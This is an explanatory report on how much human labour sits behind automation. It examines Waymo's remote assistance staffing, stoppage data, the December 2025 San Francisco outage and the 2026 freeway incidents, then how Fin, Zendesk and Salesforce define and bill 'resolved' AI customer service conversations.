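To get from staffing to a request rate, two more numbers are necessary: how long a remote assistant spends on each request, and what share of their time they are busy. Waymo publishes neither. The relationship between them is simple:

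miles per request = 340 × (seconds per request) ÷ (3,600 × share of time busy)

If remote assistants were busy half the time with requests of 30 seconds each, each assistant would handle 60 requests an hour. The cars drive 340 miles for each hour an assistant works, so there would be one request every 5.7 miles. If assistants were busy 30% of the time with requests of 60 seconds each, they would each handle 18 an hour, or one every 19 miles. The following table extends the calculation. Its values are illustrations, not estimates of what Waymo's cars do.

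| Time per request | Busy 30% of the time | Busy 50% of the time | Busy 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.1 miles | 1.9 miles | 1.2 miles |
| 30 seconds | 9.4 miles | 5.7 miles | 3.5 miles |
| 60 seconds | 19 miles | 11 miles | 7.1 miles |
| 120 seconds | 38 miles | 23 miles | 14 miles |

The same staffing could support cars that request help every mile or so, or only every 38 miles. Waymo says in its letter that an interaction "typically lasts only seconds", which gives some reason to favor the upper rows. But it also says that advice arrives within seconds on average, which requires some staff to be free when a request comes in. This suggests that staff are busy for a low share of their time and that cars therefore travel farther between requests. Without the actual numbers, it is impossible to tell which effect is larger.

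These figures also cover only requests that take up a person's time. Waymo says most requests resolve themselves before a person steps in, so the cars could be sending several times as many as the table implies.

### What California's stoppage data add

California collects one figure that narrows the range a little. Since its 2024 decision, the CPUC has required robotaxi companies to report the total number of "stoppage events" across their fleets. A stop counts if the car cannot proceed without outside assistance and stays where it is for at least 30 seconds. Outside assistance includes advice from a remote assistant and visits from roadside staff.

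Hubbard reports that remote staff helped Waymo's cars during 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 1,760 stops a day, four for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. These are probably the stoppage events that the CPUC defines, although Hubbard does not use that term.

One stop every 206 miles is far less often than any rate in the table, perhaps because the definition excludes cars that get an answer while still moving and cars that wait only 20 seconds. If most answers arrive within seconds, most requests will never appear in the state's data. If Waymo's cars requested help every 5.7 miles, the reported stops would be about 3% of all requests. At one request every 19 miles, they would be about 9%.

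If the number of Waymo's remote assistants has kept pace with mileage since February, each would handle between one and two of these stops an hour. Even if each stop took five minutes, that would fill only about eight minutes of the hour. The rest must go to shorter requests, cleanliness checks and other tasks, or to waiting. The stops therefore give a minimum for how often the cars need people, but they are a poor guide to the total work.

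Waymo disputes even the minimum. In its January 2026 reply to the CPUC, it pointed out that nobody can be certain the remote assistant's help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. This is a fair objection to treating every stop as a software failure, but it matters less for counting labor, because Waymo pays the assistant for that time whether or not the help was necessary.

While the CPUC was drafting its reporting rules, San Francisco's transport agencies argued that companies should report every call for remote assistance, even though many calls do not indicate a problem. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox wanted to report only the cars that somebody had to retrieve in person. The CPUC chose a rule between the two, so the state counts stops but not requests for remote assistance.

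### Are requests becoming rarer?

Waymo told the senator that improvements to its system have "materially reduced" requests per mile and that it expects further reductions. It did not say how large the reduction was or when it began. Waymo tracks the figure internally but considers it a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering is progressing.

The claim is plausible, because Waymo has more than 200 million miles of driving to learn from. But California's figures do not show an improvement over the short period Hubbard examines. The rate of remote assistance stops was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Waymo drove 18% more miles, so the number of stops also rose by about 18%.

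Both accounts can be correct, because Waymo was describing all requests over several years, whereas Hubbard compares a subset over six months. Waymo's cars also returned to freeways at the end of July after a break of more than two months, which may have changed the kinds of problems they had. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the rate does not always fall as the fleet drives more.

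The trend also depends on the unit used. Waymo's rides in California fell by 3% between the two quarters while its mileage rose, mostly because the cars drove more without passengers. The number of stops per 100 rides therefore rose by a fifth, from about 3.3 to 4.0, although the rate per mile did not change. A company could truthfully say that its cars need no more help than before, even while it pays for more help per ride.

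Waymo also defended withholding the number of requests by telling the senator that the raw count is "not material" to understanding how well the system performs, because most requests resolve themselves. That is a good reason not to judge the software by the raw count, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of requests that people answered or the minutes they spent on them.

May Mobility objected for a different reason, writing that the industry has no standard way of counting remote sessions, so the companies' numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". This is true of comparisons between companies, but one company's figures are comparable over time if it keeps counting in the same way. Waymo, for example, could publish an index that sets its request rate for 2023 at 100 and reports each later year's rate relative to that. Readers could then check the claim of a material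 reduction, and competitors would still not know how often its cars request help.

### How Waymo compares with Cruise and with China

The most detailed figures on requests for human help came from Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped developing robotaxis in 2024. They date from November 2023, a month after California suspended its driverless permits. The New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that remote staff assisted the cars 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas. Cruise also confirmed to CNBC that its cars used human assistance every four to five miles, and said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

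Cruise had 1.5 workers per car, counting everyone who kept the fleet running, but only one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Both ratios describe the company at the same time, so it could look absurdly labor-intensive or highly automated depending on which one people quoted.

Cruise's numbers are also useful for judging the assumptions in the table above. If each car needed attention 2% to 4% of the time and each remote assistant had 15 to 20 cars, the assistants would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time.

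If Cruise was counting only cars on the road, its 2023 ratio was about the same as Waymo's in 2026, which was 14 to 23 moving cars per person. Counting all its cars, Waymo had 43 per person, more than twice Cruise's ratio. Waymo's service covers more cities and includes freeways, and its cars may well need much less help than Cruise's did, but its staffing figure alone is not enough to establish that. If Waymo's remote assistants were busy half the time, they would be attending to the cars for about 2% to 4% of driving time, the same share Vogt reported for Cruise.

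Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, because of concerns about traffic safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers. They have since relaxed the requirement. Pony.ai, one of the main Chinese robotaxi companies, said in 2025 that it aimed for one remote assistant per 30 cars by the end of that year.

A rule requiring one person for every three cars would have required Waymo to have about 320 to 530 people on duty in February 2026 for its moving cars alone, instead of 70. The cars would have requested help just as often. A low number of cars per person can therefore reflect cautious regulators rather than weak software, and that number can rise as soon as the rule is relaxed.

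The other American developers disclosed too little in their letters for a comparison. May Mobility has a "relatively small number" of remote assistants at one site in Michigan, and most work from 9:45 a.m. to 6 p.m. Aurora staffs its two sites day and night in 12-hour shifts. Motional works from one center in Las Vegas. Zoox has several centers and monitors how busy its staff are, but gave no headcount.

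Tesla has remote staff in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, who watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns them one. The company did not say how many remote staff it has. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts five interventions by Tesla's remote operators in federal crash reports. That count can't be used to estimate the number of staff, because an intervention that goes well does not produce a crash report.

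### What happens to the ratio as fleets grow

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company plans to have 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). If staffing rose in proportion to the fleet, 20,000 cars would need about 470 remote assistants on duty, and Waymo would have to employ nearly 2,000 people to keep that many on duty around the clock.

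As its fleet grows, Waymo would probably need fewer people per car even if its software stopped improving. A small team needs a lot of spare capacity to answer a sudden burst of requests quickly. With a larger team covering several cities, a burst in one city is more likely to coincide with a quiet period in another, so each person can be busy for more of the shift without making the cars wait longer. This works only if the bursts are independent.

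## What happens when remote help is too slow or not enough?

A shared team of remote assistants works efficiently as long as different cars get stuck at different times. A power cut or an earthquake can get hundreds of cars stuck at once, and average staffing is then a poor guide to how long each car waits.

Suppose 70 remote assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any company's workload. Normally 70 requests arrive each minute, so the assistants are busy half the time and most cars get an answer almost at once. If traffic lights then fail across a city and requests rise to 210 a minute, the backlog grows by 70 every minute.

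| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 350 | 2.5 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 1,050 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 2,100 | 15 minutes |

If requests then fall back to 70 a minute, the team needs another half hour to clear the backlog. Yet the surge adds only about 4% to the day's requests and raises the share of the day that assistants spend busy from 50% to 52%. A company could truthfully publish that daily average without revealing that cars had stood in the road for 15 minutes.

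To prevent the backlog, the company would need 105 assistants on duty instead of 70, and they would be idle two-thirds of the time on an ordinary day. It could also try to reduce the number of help requests from the cars, or take cars off the road as soon as the queue starts to grow.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo reported to the state regulator in January 2026 that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can proceed, and it waits at the intersection until somebody answers.

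This caused few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo had been returning cars to its depots since about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 p.m., it suspended rides and worked faster to park or recall its cars.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, attributes the backlog to a "concentrated spike" in requests. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. Requests about dark signals are also unusually hard to handle because waiting doesn't resolve them, as it does many other requests.

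The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, which adds up to at least 53 hours of standing still. That is an average of almost two stops per car, and in more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says the count may include cars held up by ordinary congestion, so not every stop necessarily blocked a road. The regulator had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo's reply gave no durations. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives again declined to say how long cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

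*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked Muni transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

The queue alone does not easily explain delays that long. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once, the 70 assistants in the example, taking 30 seconds per request, would have answered the last one in about six minutes. Waymo may have had fewer people available, or each request may have taken much longer. Some cars may also have been unable to move after getting an answer. Stanford CIS, an internet law center, points out that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. This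 is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate problem.

A second queue formed on Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called the line 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on it in total, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

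SFMTA's timeline of a working fire near Grant Avenue shows that dispatchers sent firefighters at 5:32 p.m. and messaged driverless car companies to avoid the area. They repeated the message five minutes later, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the fire crews. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 p.m., and a dispatcher was still on hold ten minutes later. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's chief executive about the car in the meantime. Elsewhere, a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

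Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The evidence mostly supports him. The cars followed a cautious rule, and the company took almost an hour after the surge began to suspend the service. The company also had some warning, because dispatchers had made five calls to the same line during an earlier emergency on June 8, 2025, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed that regulators need to set rules for how companies use remote assistance.

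Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there ask for fewer confirmations. At the March hearing, it said it had given hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

Most of these changes reduce the number of requests but do little to add people who can answer them. That is probably the cheaper solution for power cuts, which Waymo can now recognize, but an earthquake that scattered debris across hundreds of streets could produce a surge of quite different requests. With each confirmation Waymo removes, the software alone makes a decision that a person used to check.

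### The freeway failures of autumn 2026

More remote assistants would not help a car that fails to detect that it needs help. This seems to have been the main problem on freeways in 2026, where Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed.

In May a Waymo carrying a passenger sped through a construction zone in California, and the company stopped using freeways for about two months. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software could let them enter a closed construction zone and keep driving, according to NHTSA (2026). The cars returned to freeways in late July and early August with software that was supposed to handle construction zones better (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*).

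The update did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo updated the software again on November 6. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that crews had marked off with cones, according to the federal recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

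California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, describes a very similar incident on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Either three cars entered a closure twice within a week, or one of the dates is wrong. The date matters because an incident on November 9 would mean the latest update also failed.

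The best-known incident took place on Interstate 280 on November 6. California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic to protect people clearing debris from the road, a routine maneuver called a traffic break. A Waymo approached the stopped cars and edged toward an opening near the patrol vehicles. The officers closed the gap, and the car eventually returned to its lane, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

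On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department said the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had been using freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars continued to run on city streets.

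Neither the DMV's statement nor Waymo's mentions a request for remote help in these incidents. If the cars sent none, the remote assistants had nothing to answer, and the officers and road workers in front of the cars had to react. If there were requests, the public ought to know what the assistants replied.

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. By the end of the month, Waymo had no permanent fix and was keeping the cars off freeways. The second concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but then temporarily lost sight of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed the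 software update for the second recall on November 6.

A human driver who has just seen an officer signal "stop" will usually remember it when a truck passes between them. A remote assistant could have rewound the car's video and found the officer, but only if the car had asked for help. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that such cases are hard because driving is partly social and officers can override the normal rules with a wave of the hand. During a power cut in San Francisco, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections where the traffic lights were out, so a car that asks for fewer confirmations there has to understand the officers' signals by itself.

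### Who moves a stopped car?

When remote advice fails, Waymo can send its roadside assistance team. According to an older Waymo help page, a team member will arrive "within a few minutes" and drive the passenger to their destination.

During the San Francisco power cut, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, about 4% of the recorded stops. Some of these cars were already parked out of the way. Retrievals are rare but take far more work than remote answers. If each retrieval took an employee an hour and each of the other 1,530 stops took a remote assistant one minute, the retrievals would take 63 hours and the remote answers about 26. These times are assumptions, but the number of stops would be a poor measure of the labor involved.

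Police officers and firefighters sometimes arrive before the roadside team. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a stopped car with hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may give a firefighter control to drive the car away.

In Austin, a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance even though the company answered quickly. Early on Sunday, March 1, 2026, the car was picking up a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting when it stopped sideways in the road during a U-turn, with the ambulance behind it. A police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo and got in about 30 seconds later. It took him nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving system and drive the car into a parking garage. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*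 (2026), Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance had to find another route, although police said the delay had no serious consequences.

This was a good result compared with the San Francisco outage, but it still took an officer away from the response to a mass shooting. Even with an immediate answer from Waymo, someone had to be next to the car.

TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases where emergency workers moved Waymo's cars. In Redwood City, California, highway patrol officers turned other traffic around, but a Waymo could not turn around. A Waymo employee wanted the officers to drive the car away and arrange transportation for its passenger.

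Six is a minimum, and the true number is probably much higher. Even for the San Francisco power cut, Waymo said it knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved its cars, while the city found at least four in which they moved driverless cars. The city's count covers slightly different hours and does not name the company in each case. SFMTA also expects its own figures to be too low, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork and their records were not designed to track driverless cars. Waymo has more detailed data on stops but treats the regular reports as confidential, although it voluntarily released the figures for December 20.

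Emergency workers also check on passengers. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who fell asleep on his way home. There was no driver to wake him, and he woke to find firefighters opening the car door to ask if he was all right.

At the March hearing, Waymo and San Francisco officials agreed that the company relied too much on emergency workers to remove its cars. But Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, complained that the city cannot regulate driverless car companies, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

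### What a safe stop leaves for people to do

Stopping protects people when a driverless car is unsure how to proceed. A Waymo that waits at a dark intersection avoids misreading the situation and driving into crossing traffic, but somebody may still have to get it moving again.

The amount of work a stop creates depends largely on where the car is. If it is at the curb, an employee can collect it an hour later and few people will notice, but a car stuck in the middle of an intersection for that long can hold up buses and ambulances. Passengers may also need help from Waymo's support staff. Waymo tells passengers to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened if the car cannot continue, though they may decide to get out.

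During an emergency, local officials in California can now declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter and that any car already inside must leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A car stuck waiting for a remote assistant cannot leave until someone answers or comes to move it.

San Francisco wants the state to go further and require each company to have an emergency plan that matches the size of its fleet. Companies would have to consult the city on these plans, test them in joint exercises when asked, and update them as they add cars or expand into new areas. The city is especially concerned about a major earthquake, when stopped cars could block evacuation routes and the firefighters who might move them would be needed elsewhere.

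## When does an AI customer service conversation count as resolved?

Companies need a rule for deciding when an AI customer service conversation is resolved, because a failed conversation can look the same in their records as a successful one. In both cases, the AI agent gives an answer and the customer stops writing. Many of the published rules come from price lists, because companies that sell AI agents now often charge for each problem solved. The rules differ, so one company may count a conversation as resolved when another would not.

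### A refund request from start to finish

Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI agent that the shop charged her twice for one order. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) describes how such agents work at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. The paper's examples are tasks such as tracing a card that never arrived, but a refund would follow similar steps.

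The AI agent first confirms the customer's identity and works out what went wrong, asking which order she means if that is unclear. It then retrieves the policy. Nubank converts the written procedures its employees follow into ordered steps for the software, which it calls routines. Under a routine for double charges, the agent might check whether both payments have gone through, since one may be a temporary hold that will disappear by itself. If both have, the agent refunds the second.

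The AI agent checks the account using tools, which are connections to the company's own systems. A language model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. It repeats this until it finishes the task, fails or needs something from the customer. AI customer service agents often have only 5 to 15 tools but must handle many unusual cases with them.

The refund is the riskiest step. If the payment system is slow to reply, the model may try again, and a customer who paid twice could receive two refunds. Nubank's design therefore requires that, for every action, a second identical request changes nothing. Its agents may confirm an action to the customer only after the company's system has explicitly reported success. Finally, the AI agent closes the conversation or passes it to an employee, along with what it has learned.

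A person can enter this sequence at several points:

| Point of entry | What the person does | Would the customer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Checks a large refund before the AI agent issues it | Only as a delay |
| Hand-off at the customer's request | Takes over because the customer wants a human | Yes |
| Hand-off required by the company's rules | Takes over after the AI agent has collected the details | Yes |
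| Hand-off after a failure | Takes over because a tool has stopped working or the AI agent has too little confidence in its answer | Yes |
| Silent correction | Replies before the customer asks for help, or repairs a wrong refund afterwards | Not always |

Some of these hand-offs are intentional. Intercom, which sells an AI agent called Fin, gives transaction disputes as an example of requests that a company may not want the software to resolve alone. In November 2026, Zendesk announced a product that can require human approval before another company's AI agent acts through Zendesk's software.

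Counts of human involvement can easily miss approvals and corrections made outside the conversation. If an employee approves a refund and the AI agent then finishes the conversation, there is no hand-off, so the company can count the case as fully automated. Nubank logs the inputs, outputs and errors of every tool call, and such a log should show that a refund waited for approval. But if the agent refunded the wrong amount and an employee noticed the next morning and corrected it in the payment system, the log might not show the correction.

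### Deflection, containment and resolution

Companies summarize the results of many such conversations with one of these rates:

- deflection rate = (cases that employees would have handled without the AI agent − cases that they still handle) ÷ cases that they would have handled without it
- containment rate = conversations that end without a hand-off ÷ all conversations with the AI agent
- resolution rate = conversations that the company counts as solved by the AI agent ÷ all conversations with the AI agent

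Deflection comes closest to measuring how much work the AI agent has removed, but nobody can observe how many customers would have contacted an employee without the agent. A company can estimate this from the months before it introduced the agent, or by withholding the agent from a random group of customers. A company that counts every conversation without a hand-off as deflected is actually measuring containment. The gap between the rates can be very large, as with Salesforce's 84% resolution rate and 5% drop in support cases in 2025.

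Containment is the easiest to calculate, because the software knows when it has transferred a conversation. But the numerator includes everybody who gave up.

A company's resolution rate depends heavily on which conversations it counts as resolved. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that before May 18, 2026, the company counted only "verified" resolutions, meaning conversations that had passed an AI check of whether the problem was solved. It now also counts "contained" resolutions, in which the customer asked for nothing more. According to Zendesk, these include conversations that did not pass the check, so such conversations can now raise the resolution rate.

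A day after the change took effect, Zendesk updated *What is AI resolution rate and how to measure it*, an article that defines resolution much more strictly. In it, Marshall, a vice president at Zendesk, writes that a company should count an issue as resolved only if the AI completes it with no hand-off and no repeat contact. Marshall also warns that some platforms count abandoned chats as resolved, and that containment "may overstate success without true resolution".

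Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions, and its customers can see the two categories separately on their dashboards. It also reclassified up to two years of old conversations, so those dashboards use one definition throughout. Someone comparing a resolution rate published in 2025 with one published in late 2026 has neither the separate categories nor the reclassified data, and could mistake a wider definition for better software.

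### What the companies charge for

Intercom has since renamed itself Fin, after its AI agent, and Salesforce has owned it since September 10, 2026, according to *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026). Fin and Salesforce's own Help Agent still have separate pricing rules, which the table compares with Zendesk's rule for verified resolutions.

| Event | Fin | Zendesk | Salesforce Help Agent |
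|---|---|---|---|
| The customer confirms that the answer helped | $0.99 | $1.50 or $2, after 72 quiet hours and an AI check | $2 |
| The customer goes silent after an answer | $0.99 after 24 hours | $1.50 or $2, after 72 quiet hours and an AI check | $2 after 2 hours in a chat or 10 minutes on the phone |
| The customer asks for a human | Usually no charge | No charge | No charge, unless the final feedback is positive |
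| The company's instructions send the case to an employee | $0.99 if the instruction is part of a "Procedure", otherwise no charge | No charge | No charge, unless the final feedback is positive |
| The customer returns to the same chat the next day | Intercom removes the charge | The 72 hours have not passed, so no charge | The charge stays |

#### Fin

Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer replies that the answer was satisfactory (a confirmed resolution) or leaves without asking for more help (an assumed resolution). According to Fin's pricing page, the waiting time for an assumed resolution is 24 hours, and Intercom charges for a customer who leaves frustrated with the answer unless the software detects the frustration and hands the conversation to an employee first.

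Even when a customer confirms a resolution, the problem may not be solved. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* gives "Ok thanks" as an example of a confirmation. Many people would write that after reading that a refund is on its way, before they can know whether it will arrive. The standard is even lower on the phone, where an outcome requires only that the caller asks a question, Fin gives at least one answer, and the call ends.

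Other parts of the rule are stricter. If Fin's last message was a question and the customer never replied, Intercom treats the conversation as abandoned and does not charge for it. A greeting does not count as an answer. If a customer comes back to the same conversation later, even in another billing period, Intercom removes the charge.

Since March 12, 2026, Intercom has also charged for some planned hand-offs. A company can write a Procedure, a set of steps for a particular kind of request, that ends with a transfer to an employee. For example, Intercom charges 99 cents when Fin follows a Procedure for double charges, collects the order number and passes the case to the billing team. Intercom charges nothing if the same conversation reaches the billing team through a general rule that covers all conversations, even though the team does the same work.

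Intercom justifies charging for these hand-offs by saying that Fin has done what the company designed it to do. This is a reasonable argument for the pricing, because collecting the details saves the employee some time. But it means that Fin's "outcomes" include cases that people finished. Intercom leaves these hand-offs out of Fin's resolution rate, so that rate is a better guide to automation than the number of outcomes.

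#### Zendesk

Zendesk waits until the customer has not replied for 72 hours, three times as long as Intercom waits. A language model then reads the conversation and decides whether the AI agent solved the problem. Tutova reports that a verified resolution costs businesses $1.50 if they commit to buying in advance and $2 otherwise.

Zendesk's newer plan, Zendesk Unlimited, charges from 99 cents for each "conversational outcome", whether an AI agent, an employee or both solved the problem. The plan is in early access, and Zendesk still sells its older plans. The new billing unit is a worse measure of human labor than the older one, which excluded every case that went to an employee.

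#### Salesforce

When Salesforce launched its Help Agent in June 2026, it said there would be no charge if a customer asked for a human or gave negative feedback. The formal rule is more complicated. In Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, the Salesforce executive Prasad Raje explains that a conversation counts as resolved if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The customer and the AI agent have exchanged at least two turns of messages.
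2. The customer's final feedback is not explicitly negative.
3. The conversation ends successfully without the customer asking for a human, or the final feedback is explicitly positive.

The last condition allows Salesforce to charge for a conversation that went to an employee, as long as the customer gave positive feedback at the end. Raje does not say whom the praise has to be for, so the customer might be pleased with the employee who refunded the money. Without feedback, Salesforce does not charge for a case that an employee had to handle.

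Like Fin, Salesforce counts a conversation as resolved if the customer stops replying, but it waits only two hours in a chat and 10 minutes on the phone. Martin asked what happens if a customer closes the browser tab and goes to a competitor. Raje replied that the company has "no visibility into why or what they do next".

#### What the waiting times miss

Mitchell (2026) points out in *Salesforce Debuts Help Agent & Outcome-Based Pricing* that a waiting period can catch customers who at first think their problem is solved and later find that it isn't. Salesforce's rule misses these customers because it covers only the session. Bill Staikos, founder of the consultancy Be Customer Led, similarly asked in CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent* who defines "resolved" when a customer gives up, reopens the issue or escalates it later.

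Even the longest waiting period may be too short for a refund. Card refunds commonly take several working days to reach an account. If the AI agent promises a refund on Monday and it never arrives, the customer may not become suspicious until the following week. By then Salesforce has counted a success after two hours, Intercom after a day and Zendesk, if the conversation looks satisfactory, after three days. Intercom would still reverse its charge if the customer returned to the same chat, but not if she phoned instead. A waiting period works much better for a question about opening hours than for a request whose result takes a week to appear.

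### An example with 1,000 conversations

The following numbers are invented, but they show how far the rates can diverge for the same set of conversations.

| What happens | Conversations | Problems solved by the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The customer confirms that the answer helped | 300 | 300 |
| The customer falls silent after an answer that helped | 200 | 200 |
| The customer falls silent after an answer that did not help | 150 | 0 |
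| The customer leaves before getting any answer | 50 | 0 |
| An employee takes over | 300 | 0 |

A company could truthfully report any of these results:

- Containment is 70%, because 700 conversations ended without a hand-off.
- Resolution is 65% if the company counts both the 300 confirmed answers and the 350 silences.
- Resolution is 30% if it counts only the confirmed answers.

The AI agent solved 500 problems, or 50%. None of the three results is close to that, and the company cannot calculate it because its records don't distinguish the 200 silent customers whom the agent helped from the 150 whom it did not. The company can tell only that the figure is between 30% and 65%, assuming that everybody who confirmed success was right. To narrow the range, it would have to ask some of the silent customers or check a sample of their cases.

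The resolution rate also depends on which conversations the company includes in the total. If it excludes the 50 people who left before getting an answer, on the grounds that the AI agent never had a chance to help them, the rate rises from 65% to 68%.

Under Zendesk's formulas, a perfect AI check would verify 500 conversations as resolved and class as contained the 150 in which customers went silent without being helped. If Zendesk put the 50 conversations that customers left early in the category for those without any real automation, the automated resolution rate would have been 50% before May 18, 2026 and 65% afterwards.

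#### When the unhelped customers phone

The AI agent left 200 customers without help or a hand-off, including 150 who fell silent after a useless answer and 50 who left before getting any answer. If half of them phone the company, employees handle 400 cases, a third more than the 300 hand-offs. Containment and resolution stay at 70% and 65% because the phone calls do not change what happened in the chats. A staffing plan based on the containment rate would therefore underestimate employees' workload by 100 cases.

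The other 100 customers give up. Because they create no work for employees, the service looks more automated than it would if they had insisted on an answer.

Deflection depends on what customers would have done without the AI agent, which the chat logs don't show. If all 1,000 would have contacted an employee, the agent has removed 600 cases and the deflection rate is 60%. But a chat window that answers at once attracts questions that people would otherwise have dropped or looked up themselves. If only 600 of the customers would have contacted an employee, and 400 still reached one, the agent has removed 200 of 600 cases, or 33%.

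#### What the same conversations would cost

Excluding fixed fees, Intercom would charge $643.50 for 650 resolutions, or $1.29 for each problem Fin actually solved. If 100 of the 300 hand-offs were planned steps in a Procedure, Intercom's bill would rise by $99. Salesforce would charge $1,300 for the same 650 conversations, or $2.60 for each problem solved, provided that each conversation had enough turns.

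The amount Zendesk bills depends on how accurate its AI check is. At $1.50 per resolution, the bill would be $750 with a perfect check and $975 with a check that passed every silent conversation. Zendesk runs the check and earns more if it is lenient. This gives customers a good reason to test the check, though it is not evidence that the check is lenient.

### When an employee corrects the AI agent

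The best-documented complaint about assumed resolutions concerns conversations in which employees corrected Fin's answers. It comes from bosbeest (2025), an Intercom customer whose company makes photo systems for museums and theme parks, in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*. When a photo station breaks down, visitors queue and the venue loses money. If employees saw Fin sending a stressed operator a list of useless steps, they stepped in with the right answer. Intercom counted these conversations as resolved by Fin and charged for them, because the operator had received an answer from Fin and had not yet asked for a human.

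According to bosbeest, Intercom said the rule prevents cheating. Without it, a company could avoid ever paying by having an employee reply after every correct answer from Fin, before the customer confirmed that it had helped. The risk is real, but the rule also discourages employees from helping quickly. To avoid the charge, they would have to watch the customer try the wrong steps, get frustrated and ask for a human. During a server failure, bosbeest's team already knew the cause and replied to every affected customer at once, and each reply cost about a dollar.

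Intercom's support staff first suggested better help articles and more detailed instructions for Fin. These could reduce wrong answers but could not help with an unforeseen failure. Another employee later agreed that stepping in should count as good judgment and "not something to be penalized". He recommended posting a banner and switching Fin off during an outage. A different customer proposed that Intercom waive the charge whenever an employee intervenes and investigate only the accounts where this happens unusually often. That would address cheating with little burden on honest customers.

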